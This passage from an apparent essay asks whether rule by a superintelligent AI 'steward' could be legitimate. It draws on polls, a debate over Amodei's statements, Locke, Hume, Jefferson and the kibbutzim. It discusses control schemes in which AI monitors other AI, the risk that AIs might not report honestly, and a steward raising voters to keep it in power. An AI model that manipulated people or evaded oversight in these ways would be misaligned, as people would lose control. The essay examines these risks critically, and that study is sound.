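Teslo's objection is the clearest example. An employee of a large AI company told her that he would not have chosen permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying. In her essay, she doubts that democracy would mean much under such a regime and cannot see when most people would have agreed to it. Her objection would apply even to a steward that taught nobody anything, because somebody would still have to put it in charge.

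*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) adds evidence that most Americans would not consent. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies describe as successes. Of these respondents, 68 per cent said humans should make all major decisions, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Answers to questions about an unfamiliar future can depend heavily on the wording, and the respondents had not lived under a steward. Their children might well answer differently after living under one. Still, the poll makes it difficult to claim that the public has already agreed.

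Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denied that he wanted a handover. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, describes his response to a report by the news site Axios that some people at Anthropic thought advanced AI could eventually take over decisions humans now make. Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy and argued that even if a central authority could decide things more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug.

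His critics pointed to other statements by him and his colleagues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that he predicted in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders", and in February 2026 spoke of turning some safety-critical decisions over to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh lists the co-founder Tom Brown among those who expect a "handoff", and notes that Amodei once named Banks's Culture as the closest picture of a good future.

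None of this proves that Amodei was insincere. Predicting that AIs will lead is different from wanting them to, and his remark about safety-critical decisions fits his distinction between tasks and government. Colleagues can disagree with their chief executive. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often critical of AI companies, checked the denial against Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent with them. Admiring the Culture is harder to reconcile with the denial, since the Minds govern in most of the ways that matter, but people can admire a novel without wanting to live by it.

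Tasks may be harder to separate from government than Amodei's denial suggests. Drafting a country's budget, inspecting its schools and running its power stations are all tasks. If AI does them, parliament can still reject the budget, but it may have nobody left who could write another one. The AI would then be close to having the final say, even though nobody had decided to hand it over. To avoid this, people would have to stay able to do without the AI, or at least to replace it with another.

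In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) makes the broader complaint that nobody voted for the project of replacing people with machines. The more an invention threatens to change who governs, the more reasonable it is to expect a vote. Nobody voted for the printing press either, but its inventor didn't expect it to do nearly everyone's job.

Others tried to describe how people could keep control. According to Mowshowitz, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to use AI to monitor other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones, and people would use that lead to keep the misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. Barak's plan would also need a limit on the pace of progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would address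 the source of the problem more directly than a new constitution, because the gap in ability is the main reason people could not resist a steward.

Mowshowitz thinks these ideas do not yet amount to a plan. As far as he can tell, every alternative to handing control to AIs either involves something worse or would not last. The only plan he knows of that is better than a handover is not to build superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies know how unpopular a handover is but have nothing better to offer, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the rest.

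Mowshowitz's argument relies on the claim that people couldn't keep control of something much more capable than themselves for long. Barak could answer that they might manage it if the gap in capability grew slowly and other AIs helped them. But then people would depend on those AIs to report honestly, and might eventually be unable to check whether they did. Not building superintelligence would also be difficult, since every company and country that could build it would have to hold back. Mowshowitz could accept this and still be right that the other plans are worse. He also says he would welcome a better one.

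Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if they had to give up all agency, control and voice. A dying patient might disagree, but she might not have to choose, since an AI might be able to design the drug without governing anyone.

### Could the first generation consent for the rest?

Suppose every adult in the valley had voted for the steward in Bea's grandparents' time, after a long and honest debate. That would be far more consent than Teslo can find today. Her grandparents could perhaps give up their own say in how the valley was run, but it is much less clear that they could give up Bea's.

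John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a man may bind himself by a promise but cannot bind his children or their descendants. He held that each child has to consent on growing up, and thought that most people do so tacitly, by staying in a country and enjoying its protection.

David Hume found this unconvincing. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he asked whether a poor peasant with no savings and no foreign language was really free to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and is then said to accept the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. If a steward governed the whole world, Bea would have nowhere else to go, even if she had the savings and languages the peasant lacked.

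Thomas Jefferson proposed a remedy in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and that no generation may make a perpetual constitution. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years. After that, those who had agreed to a law would no longer be a majority, so he thought every law should lapse after 19 years unless people renewed it. Madison replied that the living also benefit from what the dead have built, and that regular expiry would cause a great deal of disorder. He preferred to treat people's silence as agreement as long as they could repeal a law. Jefferson had already argued in his letter that a power of repeal was not as good, because factions and private interests could easily obstruct it.

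A valley could follow Jefferson and vote every 19 years on whether to keep its steward. If the steward has to leave when it loses, the voters have the final say, at least on that day, and it is a steward only between votes. If it may ignore the result, the vote only measures opinion.

Even a binding vote would be less reassuring than it looks, because the steward has raised the voters and can foresee how they will vote. Suppose that Bea's generation doesn't know whether its steward is good or bad and thinks the two equally likely. If a good steward would win the vote with a probability of 0.95 and a bad one with a probability of 0.5, then a win raises the probability that it is good to

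0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.66.

But if a bad steward could raise its voters to like it, it would also win with a probability of 0.95, and the result would be

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95) = 0.5.

The voters would have learned nothing. A dictator who controls the schools has the same advantage, but his control is much less exact.

An honest steward could try to keep the vote meaningful by letting its opponents run some of the schools, making sure everyone knows people from places without a steward, and training enough villagers to run the valley if it left. The training may matter most, because if nobody remembers how to run the waterworks, voters will keep the steward whatever they think of it.

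### Founders and their children

The founders of a culture also choose it for their children, who have not agreed to it. Early in the twentieth century, socialist settlers in Palestine founded communal villages called kibbutzim. In most of them, children slept in a children's house rather than with their parents. The founders hoped to raise people who cared about the whole community and to free women from some domestic work.

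Many of those children disliked the arrangement. When they became parents, they often wanted to keep their children at home at night, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had given up communal sleeping. The founders had planned a culture, believed in it and raised their children in it from birth. It still didn't last, because it depended on those children to continue it, and they could vote against it in the village assembly.

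Some founders try harder to bind their descendants. West Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic commitments to human dignity and democracy. Yet its final article allows for the German people to freely adopt a new constitution. Even without that article, Germans could stop obeying the old one, as people have done with many constitutions that were meant to last for ever.

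Alexander's side can fairly point out that if legitimacy requires every generation's consent, no existing society is legitimate either. Ana never agreed to the laws of her valley or to the language she speaks. Lack of consent at the start therefore does not distinguish Bea's steward from Ana's culture. It also does not show that raising Bea was wrong, since somebody had to raise her and nobody could have asked her first.

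But nobody had to give her a ruler she could never remove. A steward's founders would be deciding for everyone who came after them, as the founders of a kibbutz do, but they would also be taking away the means the kibbutz children used to undo their founders' decision. If the steward promised to leave on request, and its character made it keep such promises, Bea's generation would get those means back, and the arrangement would be closer to a very capable civil service than to a steward.

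Refusing a steward also imposes something on later generations. Some of their members will die of diseases that it would have cured, and they won't have consented to that. But later generations can still decide to build one, whereas people born under a steward can't choose to have been born without it and may be unable to get rid of it. This difference is a good reason to wait, unless waiting lets somebody else build a worse one first.
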